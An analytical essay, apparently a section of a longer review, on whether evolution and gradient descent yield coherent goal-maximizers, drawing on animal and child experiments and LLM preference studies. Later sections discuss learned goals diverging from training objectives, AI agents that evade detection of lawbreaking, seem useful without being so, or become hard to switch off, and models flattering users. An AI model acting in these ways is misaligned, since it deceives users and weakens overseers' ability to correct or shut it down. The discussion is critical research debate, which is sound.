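Starlings provide some evidence that framing effects have an old evolutionary origin. In an experiment described in the systematic review, the birds learned to expect either one food pellet or seven, and then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Birds that expected seven were more willing to gamble than birds that expected one, much as people seek risk when they expect more than they are offered. Hunger probably doesn't explain this, because if the birds that expected seven were better fed, they would avoid the gamble under the energy-budget rule.

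These similarities may not come from a common ancestor. *Nonhuman gamblers* notes that humans and capuchins have evolved separately for 35 million years, so each species could have acquired the same bias independently. Results also vary between experiments. *Rationality and cognitive bias in captive gorillas' and orang-utans' economic decision-making* reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and rhesus macaques each sought risk in some studies and avoided it in others.

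Both origins would be hard to reconcile with the view that the biases come only from a mismatch between evolved minds and modern environments. They also count against the view that the biases persist because they do little harm to fitness. Biases with no effect on fitness should vary haphazardly between species, except perhaps where no available mutation could have removed them.

### Which explanations count against selection for coherence

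A human inconsistency caused by a mismatch between modern and ancestral environments is compatible with the argument that selection removes waste. Other inconsistencies may have persisted because they reduced fitness so little that selection against them was weak. Under either explanation, people should be more consistent in choices that were frequent and important to their ancestors.

Selection may have favored the inconsistent choices produced by rules that suit natural environments. This is evidence against the claim that selection makes each choice fit one fixed ranking of options, although such a rule as a whole may still maximize fitness. Limits on computation are also evidence against the claim that selection produces perfectly coherent maximizers. Selection can still favor coherence under these limits, but only until further consistency would take more energy or time than it saves.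 Error management is less relevant because the choices it predicts can be coherent.

The best explanation probably differs from one inconsistency to another. Circular preferences among gambles seem to be uncommon outside tasks designed to produce them. Such tasks had little effect on our ancestors, so weak selection against these preferences or a mismatch with ancestral environments is enough to explain them. Framing effects are stronger evidence against coherence. They occur in simple choices, and something like them appears in starlings and apes, which suggests that they result from a useful rule or a limit of nervous systems.

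Fawcett and colleagues leave open whether judging outcomes by how they differ from expectations could be useful, because in a slowly changing world a change may indicate what comes next. If so, framing effects should be stronger in species whose food supply changes predictably. If the limits of nerve cells cause framing effects, they should instead be strongest where an animal has to judge rewards over a very wide range.

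## Whether more intelligent creatures are more coherent

If limited nervous systems cause some inconsistent choices, more intelligent creatures might be more consistent. They can notice that their choices conflict, work out what they lose as a result, and choose differently. Many arguments about AI risk assume that this process continues until a superintelligent system pursues a single goal with complete consistency.

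Intelligence might instead make creatures less coherent by giving them more goals, which can conflict, and more contexts to respond to. An animal that wants only food can rank everything by calories. A dinner guest also wants to be polite, and so takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues that maximizing one fixed function is a very strong constraint on behavior, and that it should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. He therefore predicts that smarter agents will be less coherent, and calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

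### A survey of impressions

Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory by surveying 14 scientists he knew, who had worked in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 well-known AI models, non-human organisms, people and institutions. Five people ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked these six to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behavior, how well the behavior fitted a consistent set of goals, and how little it undermined itself. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis.

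Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The raters also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this gap, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if it increases fitness.

The survey measured impressions, and the raters agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence, perhaps partly because of the question itself. A moth that flies into every lamp follows one rule consistently but undermines itself, so raters could score it differently depending on which part of the question they focused on. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledges that people may see intelligent animals as incoherent because they don't understand the animals' plans. A crow that hides a nut, digs it up and hides it elsewhere looks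 erratic to someone who hasn't noticed another crow watching.

Even if more intelligent creatures are less coherent, they can still be better at getting what they want. Suppose one agent has 10 units of ability and applies 90% of them toward its goals, while another has 100 units and applies half. The second applies 50 units and the first only 9. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argues that what matters is how much a system influences its environment, and that the survey is too weak to support Sohl-Dickstein's conclusions.

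### Consistency by age and ability

Budget experiments give a more objective measure. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, let children and undergraduates choose among combinations of potato chips and fruit juice from 11 lists, and each participant received one of the combinations they had chosen. Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (2012), in *Are the smart kids more rational?*, gave 100 Belgian children nine similar choices among grapes, mandarins and biscuits. The percentages of participants whose choices contained no contradictions were:

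| Group | Two goods (Harbaugh and colleagues) | Three goods (Bruyneel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | | 31% |
| Second grade | 26% | |
| Third grade | | 48% |
| Sixth grade | 62% | 53% |
| Undergraduates | 65% | 92%, in a similar experiment |
| Simulated random choice | 2% | 13% |

Consistency clearly increases during childhood, but the two experiments gave conflicting results on whether it keeps increasing after about age 11. Undergraduates are also a select group, so comparing them with schoolchildren mixes the effects of age and ability.

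The evidence on ability among children of the same age is weak. Harbaugh and colleagues found no significant relationship between mathematics scores and consistency among 37 sixth graders. Bruyneel and colleagues found that teachers rated consistent and inconsistent children similarly in both mathematics and language. When the researchers analyzed the two skills together, children who were better at mathematics were more consistent and children who were better at language were less so. But most children who are good at one are good at the other, so these estimates depend on the minority with uneven skills, and the mathematics result is only marginally significant. Among Dutch adults, Choi and colleagues found that more educated people were slightly more consistent.

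People can also use their intelligence to look consistent. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their experiment on economics faculty and graduate students, who knew the theory. Most chose only chips or only juice to avoid contradictions. They said afterward that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred.

Framing effects seem to develop in the opposite direction. Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, gave framing problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The younger children attended to differences in quantity and showed no framing effects. Adults do show them, as in the problem about a disease that would kill 600 people, so people must acquire this inconsistency as they grow up. Fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and Ellis were testing, predicts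 this because it holds that children move from calculation toward intuition as they develop.

Both predictions are therefore partly right about people. Growing up helps them keep track of quantities across several choices, but it also makes them more responsive to how someone describes a choice.

### Why selection stops short of perfect intelligence

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, define intelligence as a positive correlation between an individual's behavior and its reproductive success. Suppose an animal chooses action A with probability f and action B otherwise, and that each individual's luck is independent. Its average number of offspring is then

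f·μ_A + (1 − f)·μ_B + ρσ√(f(1 − f)),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average numbers of offspring from the two actions, σ is the standard deviation of A's advantage over B, and ρ is the correlation between choosing A and the size of that advantage. The first two terms describe an animal that chooses blindly, and the last term is the contribution of intelligence.

In the earlier example of betting on the weather, a correct bet yields two offspring and a wrong bet yields none. When each animal has its own weather, one that always bets on sun averages 1.5 offspring. One that always foresees the weather bets on sun 75% of the time, and its ρ is 1. With a σ of 1.73, the formula gives it 1.25 + 0.75, or 2 offspring.

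Selection doesn't make foresight perfect, because foresight requires attention, memory and other faculties that take resources away from reproduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal that is right with probability p loses 8(p − 0.75)² offspring as a result. Its average number of offspring is then 2p − 8(p − 0.75)², which is highest, at 1.625, when p is 0.875. With perfect foresight, the animal would lose half an offspring and average 1.5, the same as if it always bet on sun. Selection therefore stops at an accuracy of 87.5%. Brennan and Lo add that several levels of intelligence can coexist if the loss depends on the environment.

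Each animal in the model makes only one choice between two actions, so the model can't show whether choices become transitive. But consistency takes resources too, so the same limit should apply to it. A species that evolves a larger brain will use the added capacity for whatever produces the most offspring, perhaps remembering food stores or recognizing rivals. So we shouldn't expect intelligence and coherence to be related in the same way in all animals.

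### The preferences of AI models

Researchers can test AI models of very different ability on identical questions, which is hard to do with animals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, presenting each pair in both orders, and combined the answers into a probability of choosing one over the other.

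They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has a utility that varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

This function predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. Circular preferences became rarer with scale and made up less than 1% of triples in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choice. An animal with a stable ranking would have to pick its preferred option about 99% of the time to match that rate. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. These results support the prediction that intelligence removes inconsistency.

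But the method hides some kinds of inconsistency. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that the small model Llama 3.2 3B always chose whichever option came first. If researchers average over both orders, such a model seems indifferent between the options, although its choices depend entirely on their irrelevant order. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias and GPT-4o had little or none, so this inconsistency also seems to shrink with scale.

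Asking a model to choose one of two options can also create preferences it would not otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes tests in which 24 models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Models' answers can also depend on how a question is presented. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models' answers to a survey about values changed greatly when the researchers reversed the answer scale or changed the response format, neither of which affects the meaning. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) likewise finds that the preferences researchers infer depend on how they phrase the question. It points out that people are inconsistent too, so the useful question is whether models are less consistent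 than the people they stand in for.

A model's choices can vary this much and still have a stable average, because variations in opposite directions can cancel out. The average shows the model's general tendency, but any particular answer may not follow it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. Such a model would resemble the professor who ranks meeting places by their distance from a different building each day.

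### Systematic and random errors

Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues later replaced impressions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence". With squared error, which is one of the measures they used, different patterns of answers to a question with four options give these results:

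| Pattern of answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 40% of the time, each wrong answer 20% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. The pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although accuracy was similar in both. It therefore doesn't seem to arise only because harder questions take more reasoning.

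As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more systematic, while their errors on the hardest questions tended to become more random, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

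Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a high share of variance in the error is not reassuring, because the measure ignores the error's size. The measure would also rate a rock as perfectly coherent, because a rock's behavior does not vary.

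The last row of the table suggests another objection. A model that pursues the same harmful goal in one attempt out of ten, and otherwise behaves well, would score as 90% incoherent, which would not reassure someone worried about that goal. The method also needs tasks with a known correct answer, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals. The finding about long reasoning is still useful because it held for every model and kind of task they tried. But the experiments date from the summer of 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

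### Consistent answers and consistent actions

Mazeika and colleagues measured which outcomes models prefer, and Hägele and colleagues measured how models fail at tasks, so their findings don't contradict each other. A model could have consistent preferences and still fail in inconsistent ways, just as a student who is sure she wants to pass may guess at random on the hardest exam questions.

Stating a preference also takes one step, whereas pursuing a goal takes many. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time. In a long task, each action changes the situation for the next, so small errors can accumulate.

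Suppose a ship drifts one kilometer to the left or right at random every hour. After 100 hours it is typically about 10 kilometers off course, even if the captain never changed her destination. If she checks the ship's position every hour and corrects half of the error, the ship typically stays within about 1.2 kilometers of its course. Acting consistently over time therefore depends on correcting errors as well as on having a stable goal.

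Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of a model's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging works for exam questions, but a system that acts in the world usually can't undo an action and try again, so it needs another way to detect and correct its mistakes. A thermostat corrects its errors without being able to state a preference, and it can keep a room near the same temperature for years.

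## Whether the lesson carries over to training by gradient descent

AI models acquire their preferences, and their errors, through gradient descent. A model's behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. For each batch of training examples, a computer calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, a score of the model's errors. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Like natural selection, this process accumulates small improvements without a plan.

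AI researchers draw two inferences from evolution about training by gradient descent. The first is that training on an objective need not produce a system that pursues it. The second is that training need not produce a coherent maximizer of anything. Either could be true without the other. Many warnings about AI describe a system that pursues the wrong goal with perfect consistency, like an animal that always takes the sweeter food.

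### How a learned goal can differ from the training objective

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave this argument its standard vocabulary in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A trained system may itself be an optimizer, which searches through possible actions for one that serves some goal. They call such a system a mesa-optimizer and its goal the mesa-objective. The base objective is what the training process uses to score the system. Their example from nature is humans, because selection shaped us for reproduction but we search for ways to get food, company or status.

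The objective a system learns can differ from the one it was trained on, because training compares systems only by what they do in training. Suppose a program learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always a green door. A program that seeks exits and one that seeks green doors would get the same score, but they would behave differently in a maze where a green door led to a closet.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* sums up their main example: evolution optimized people purely for reproductive fitness, yet people don't mind wearing condoms, so we shouldn't expect training an AI to go any better. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares made the same point with the taste for sugar and fat, which served our ancestors well before people invented foods like Oreos. A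 small difference between what people wanted and what helped them became a large one when technology improved.

Soares had earlier stressed that ignorance doesn't explain the gap between human goals and genetic fitness. Apes can't reason about their fitness, so they need hunger and lust to guide them. Humans can, but gaining that ability didn't make them start eating for the sake of their genes. He expects something similar in AI at what he calls the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behavior doesn't.

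In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguishes two claims. The modest one is that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value, and the low birth rates of rich societies support it well. The more controversial one is that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that ours include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Birth rates don't settle the second claim, because it depends on how far the AI's goals would be from ours and what it could do to pursue them.

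### Whether people are a good example

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, doubts that selection ever targeted fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he imagines breeding moths to be lighter in color. The breeder starts with 100 moths, and 60% of their copies of a color gene are the light version. All the moths with two light copies breed, along with three quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, a light copy leaves 45 copies of itself on average and a dark copy leaves 32.5.

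These two numbers are the fitnesses of the gene's versions, and they measure how strongly the breeder favors light moths. The breeder was aiming for color rather than fitness, and if he had wanted dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness. The favored trait also changes in nature. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later reversed this. Sotala concludes that selection shaped people for many traits at different times, such as caring for their children and sexual jealousy, and that people mostly still pursue what those traits make them want.

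He thinks contraception is a poor example of a break with the past. People limited the size of their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraceptives, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. On his account, evolution gave people a way of weighing children against other things that they still use.

This describes what people do well, but it doesn't close the gap between what they do and what would serve reproduction. A way of weighing options that once served reproduction fairly well can serve it badly in a rich society without changing. Similarly, the program that seeks green doors hasn't changed when it walks into the closet.

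Sotala also draws a hopeful conclusion. AI developers, unlike nature, can keep the selection criterion constant, so an AI should be more likely to keep doing what they selected it for. A reply in the comments on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* points out that a constant criterion is not enough. When a species moves from a cold climate to a warm one, selection first favors long fur and then short fur, but it has favored the rule "long in the cold, short in the warm" all along, and some animals have evolved that rule. Selection, like training, favors every rule that fits the criterion in the situations that occur, and complicated rules are at a disadvantage, so an AI may acquire whichever simple rule gives the right answers in training.

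Sotala accepts that an AI's behavior may shift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but he objects to the claim that human history shows it will shift catastrophically by default. His critic in the comments finds the weaker claim worrying enough, because some drives leave the choice of action to reasoning. Unlike the drive to breathe, curiosity and the fear of death can lead people to do things nobody has done before, such as eradicating smallpox. Sotala answers that people in the distant past would have understood the motive, since they hated disease too. This is true, but a familiar motive can still have unfamiliar effects, and the danger of a powerful AI depends on the effects.

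Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* and counts humanity as a success for evolution. He grants that people don't usually think about fitness, but argues that only their actual fitness matters. By his estimate, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence commonly led animals to abandon reproduction, there should be traces of other clever species that built things and then died out, and he knows of none.

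One critic replies that selection favors genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whether or not the population grows. Like defection in the prisoner's dilemma, such genes can spread even if they lower average reproduction. The size of the population is therefore the wrong measure of success under selection, and people often knowingly pass up chances to increase their genes' share. Cannell answers that his argument requires only that humanity has not failed by some reasonable measure.

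His point counts against the idea that a system with the wrong goals must immediately ruin the outcome its maker wanted. But the human population grew while children were still hard to avoid, and whole societies have chosen small families for only a few generations. If human goals and reproductive success have diverged only recently, we would expect a large population today.

### Whether capable systems become coherent

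Shard theory, developed by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, explains how a learner could end up with many goals instead of a single one. A reward strengthens the computations that led to it, making them more active in similar situations later. For example, a robot rewarded for picking up litter in a park and for greeting visitors at a gate would learn to look for litter when it is in a park and for people when it is at a gate. Shard theorists call these learned tendencies shards, and they define a value as a contextual influence on decisions.

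The theory therefore supports both inferences. The robot wants litter and visitors, although its training maximized reward. It also would not trade litter for visitors at a fixed rate, because each shard's strength depends on where the robot is.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* uses shard theory to argue against expecting AI systems to be maximizers. It defines strong coherence as approximately maximizing expected value under a single fixed utility function over states of the world. According to the essay, no animal is strongly coherent, and deep learning is unlikely to produce systems that are. Its main evidence is that mammals value play, friendship and love for their own sake, even though these evolved because they aided survival and reproduction.

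That evidence shows only that mammals have several goals besides fitness. An animal with a dozen goals can be perfectly coherent if it trades them off at steady rates. Framing effects are better evidence for the essay's view. The essay describes its whole argument as low-confidence speculation and calls for experiments on whether systems become more coherent as they grow. Larger language models have more consistent preferences, though their mistakes on the hardest questions tend to become more random.

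Defenders of shard theory accept that intelligence removes some inconsistency. One commenter on the essay describes growing coherence as shards getting in each other's way less often. Turner compares utility to a measuring stick. If he cares about dogs and diamonds, thinking in terms of utility can stop him from wasting resources that would have brought him more of both. But he doesn't conclude that he must apply one utility function to everything for the rest of his life.

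They also doubt that a capable agent would choose to become a maximizer. Most people would refuse a pill that made them maximize a simple utility function, because it would remove much of what they care about. An AI with many values would have the same reason to refuse such a change.

An objection is that someone might build a maximizer anyway. One commenter argues that a developer can always put a capable mind inside a loop that proposes plans, scores each by how well it serves a fixed goal, and carries out the best. Another expects that the first advanced systems, even if incoherent, will help build coherent ones, just as humans built computers more reliable than human brains. The essay's author answers that nobody knows how to design a highly intelligent system directly, so developers can only find one through a search such as gradient descent, and that searches produce systems with many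 values that depend on context.

The loop seems feasible, but it is only as coherent as its scorer. If a language model scores the plans, and its scores depend on how the plans are worded, the loop will choose inconsistently even though it always picks the highest score. A fixed goal is easier to maintain when a simple program can measure success, as in Go. This may be why AlphaZero, a board-game program whose only goal is winning, is a convincing example of a focused system but a poor guide to how an AI would run a company.

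The kind of training may also matter. Predicting text gives a model a target in every context, whereas reinforcement learning often rewards only a few results. One commenter on the essay therefore expects reinforcement learning to produce narrower, sharper goals. If so, models should pursue particular outcomes more persistently after reinforcement learning than before it.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) denies that evolution points toward a single goal. He describes values as "vicarious selectors", the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Evolution added such mechanisms one after another, from cell membranes that keep out toxins to human social norms. They work on different problems over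 different timescales, and according to Heylighen they never combine into one utility function. He considers their inconsistency useful, because a concern that loses out in one situation can take over in the next.

Heylighen's examples are a person who eats freely when hungry and remembers a diet when less hungry, and an animal that switches from approach to escape when a twig cracks. Neither need be inconsistent, because the person's needs change with hunger and the animal has learned that a predator may be near. Heylighen says that the selectors evolved to pick the actions most likely to increase fitness, which is close to as-if maximization. He makes a plausible case that no part of an animal calculates total utility, but he doesn't show that no utility function could describe the animal's behavior.

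Heylighen adds an argument about computation that would apply to any intelligent system. A chess player with about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, more than any computer could examine. The real world offers far more possibilities, so an agent has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen thinks it needs many values to identify what is relevant.

But the impossibility of exact maximization doesn't rule out approximate maximization. Chess programs can't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they beat every human player by using rules of thumb to pursue one goal. Heylighen's stronger point is that such rules are much harder to find outside games, because an agent there can't easily tell whether a step has brought it closer to its goal.

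### Where gradient descent differs from selection

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ, but they don't find the differences reassuring. On their book's website, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* notes that AI models learn by imitating text and solving artificial problems, while humans evolved in hunter-gatherer groups, where they had to cooperate and find mates. They take this as a reason to expect AI to lack human love and friendship. Another page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, adds that any method of growing a superintelligence, even one with no direct parallel in biology, will probably run into complications. But each difference affects the two inferences differently, and several weaken one of them.

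| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Inference it mainly weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome, which builds a brain that learns | The weights that produce the behavior | That the system will pursue something else |
| Source of improvements | Random mutation | A calculated direction for every weight | That the system will stay incoherent |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | A loss that a designer chooses and can revise | That the system will pursue something else |
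| Surroundings | Rivals that also evolve | Mostly fixed data | That the system will stay incoherent |

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs of DNA. At two bits each, they fit in less than 800 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 genomes. Genes therefore can't set the connections individually. They build a brain that learns, and they influence what it finds pleasant or painful. Selection had no direct way to give anyone the goal of leaving descendants. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts each weight individually. The language model Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

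Pope (2023) objects to the evolution analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He estimates that a brain makes at least 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. When a person dies, what their brain learned is lost, apart from what culture passes on. He argues that to repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards weren't based on the developer's goals, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that designs it, and leave it unsupervised. He also denies that modern people are ancestral people in new surroundings. Each person learns from birth, so he likens ancestral and modern humans to two systems that went through different training. He thinks the right comparison for training an AI is learning within a lifetime.

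The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces this dispute to one about the human mind. In a reply to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he says that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, whereas Cosmides and Tooby think that learning within a lifetime matters less. He places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to Cosmides and Tooby. If Byrnes is right, a genome resembles the code a programmer writes before training starts, which is the comparison favored in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, selection shaped our particular desires more directly, and contraception is more informative about training.

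Pope goes too far in saying that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out most arguments by analogy. His preferred comparison, learning within a lifetime, also leaves part of the original worry in place, because people don't simply pursue whatever their brains reward. Someone who knows that heroin would feel wonderful may refuse to try it because of what it would do to her family. Still, her love of her family grew out of years of rewarding experience with them, so her values are much closer to her brain's rewards than to genetic fitness. Learning within a lifetime therefore suggests a smaller gap between what a system is trained on and what it values than evolution does. An AI that kept learning on its own after release would again have two layers, its original training and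 its later learning, and the gap could widen.

In a network with a million weights, a small random change to all of them, analogous to a mutation, achieves on average only about 0.08% of the improvement that an equally large change in the best direction would, even counting only the half of random changes that help. Selection partly makes up for this by testing many variants at once, but it can't remove harmful mutations whose effects are so small that chance outweighs them. Gradient descent can correct even very rare mistakes. In a billion training examples, it would have about 100,000 chances to correct a habit that raises the loss in one example out of 10,000.

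So inconsistencies that survived in animals because they did so little harm may not survive in AI models, provided they affect the loss. If a model has circular preferences among three options that never appear together in its training, nothing corrects them, just as nothing corrected our ancestors' choices among gambles they never met. Gradients also don't help to choose between goals that do equally well in training. If the exits in training are always green doors, a model that seeks exits and one that seeks green doors have the same loss, so gradient descent doesn't favor either.

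Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because developers usually can't calculate how each word or action affects the result. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Heylighen, following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, compares this to evolution's trial and error.

Nobody supervises natural selection, but developers can test a model in unusual situations. If they notice that a maze-solving model prefers green doors, for example, they can add training mazes in which green doors lead nowhere. This is the best reason to expect that an AI will pursue its training objective more closely than people pursue fitness. But developers can correct only the mismatches they think to test for.

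Training also has a problem that evolution doesn't, because the designer's loss may not capture what the designer wants. Heylighen calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. He argues that AI has no desire to dominate, since people select it for being useful and it has no body to keep alive. He also expects models to absorb ordinary human values from the texts they learn to predict, so that an AI asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using people as raw material. But he acknowledges that models often flatter their users, sometimes to the point of encouraging delusions. Selection for usefulness has produced a tendency to please, a proxy much like a taste for sugar, so a model can have a harmful goal even if it has no urge to survive.

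A loss also puts less pressure on a system to be coherent than survival does. A bird that flies in circles burns energy it could have used to raise chicks, but a model that tries three contradictory approaches before reaching the right answer gets full marks unless its developers penalize long answers.

The strongest theoretical reasons for doubting that selection maximizes anything come from cases where an organism's success depends on what its rivals do. Defectors can spread while average fitness falls, and the three types of side-blotched lizard replace one another in an endless cycle. A model that learns from a fixed set of examples avoids these problems because its loss doesn't depend on what other models do. Its training has a stable target, and small enough steps reliably lower the loss. But a training process that reliably lowers the loss need not produce a model with goals. A network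 that learns to label photographs may reach a very low loss without having any goals, coherent or otherwise.

Training on fixed data also removes a source of pressure toward coherence, because there is no rival to exploit a model's circular preferences. Some AI systems do train against opponents. A critic of Sotala gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which learned partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beats weak opponents may stop working once they learn to defend against it. The best tactics change, as they do for competing animals, but Sotala points out that the reward is always for winning.

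## Whether competition among deployed AI systems works like natural selection

Deployed AI models compete for customers, unlike a model learning from a fixed set of examples. Developers run more copies of the models that sell, base new versions on them and retire the others. If this works like natural selection, it might push AI systems toward the consistency that training alone may not give them, but it might also spread traits that nobody wanted.

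### Whether AI systems meet the conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants must spread faster than others because of how they differ. None of these conditions mentions genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three. (Here, an AI system's fitness is the rate at which it spreads, counted in running copies or computing power.)

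AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different purposes. Hendrycks expects many systems to improve side by side, rather than one quickly outpacing the rest. If a single system did take over, selection would have little variation to act on.

Inheritance is easy to establish, since developers can copy a model exactly, retrain an old one or teach a new one to imitate it. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits its design, data and training tasks from earlier ones. Hendrycks points out that the Price equation requires only that successive versions resemble each other, so models don't have to reproduce in the ordinary sense.

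His example of differences in fitness is web browsers. Google's Chrome gained users by adding useful features, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer became slow and stopped working properly on many sites. Microsoft issued its last version in 2022 and moved to a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to a competitor.

It is less clear for AI systems what counts as an individual or its offspring. A retired model may have no running copies even though ten successors were trained on its outputs. Its fitness would be zero if measured by copies but high if measured by descendants.

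The conditions also don't determine how fast selection works. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that redesign themselves within minutes. At present, developers control the process, and a cycle of training and deployment takes roughly three months to a year, so a decade contains 10 to 40 generations. If one design spreads 1% faster than its rival per generation, the ratio of its numbers to the rival's grows by only 49% in 40 generations. Selection therefore needs large differences in how fast designs spread to have much effect in a decade, although developers can deliberately change a design in a single step.

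### Whether selection favors selfish systems

Hendrycks calls an AI system's behavior selfish if it spreads the system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense. He predicts that the most successful AI systems will be selfish too.

Suppose one company instructs its AI agent not to break the law, and a competitor instructs its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The competitor's agent has all the options of the law-abiding agent and some others. If it makes more money, other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects similar selection for systems that merely appear useful and for systems that are hard to switch off. If a company has built one system into its daily operations and can easily do without another, it is more likely to still be running the first a year later. He adds that selection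 can make AI systems behave as though they intended to maximize their fitness, even if they have no such intention.

Extra options help only if the agent uses them well and the law is weakly enforced. If illegal trades earn $100 a day but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a $200,000 fine, they lose $100 a day on average, and the law-abiding agent does better.

Hendrycks also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn by themselves and perform far better, but that even their makers don't fully understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up a safety property when it conflicts with performance, but not that the resulting systems are selfish.

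The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that human choice of models resembles breeding more than selection in the wild. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do, but a breeder decides which dogs have puppies and can avoid breeding from those that bite. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't make a population selfish. That depends on which traits lead to more copies, and for AI systems this depends largely on what people choose.

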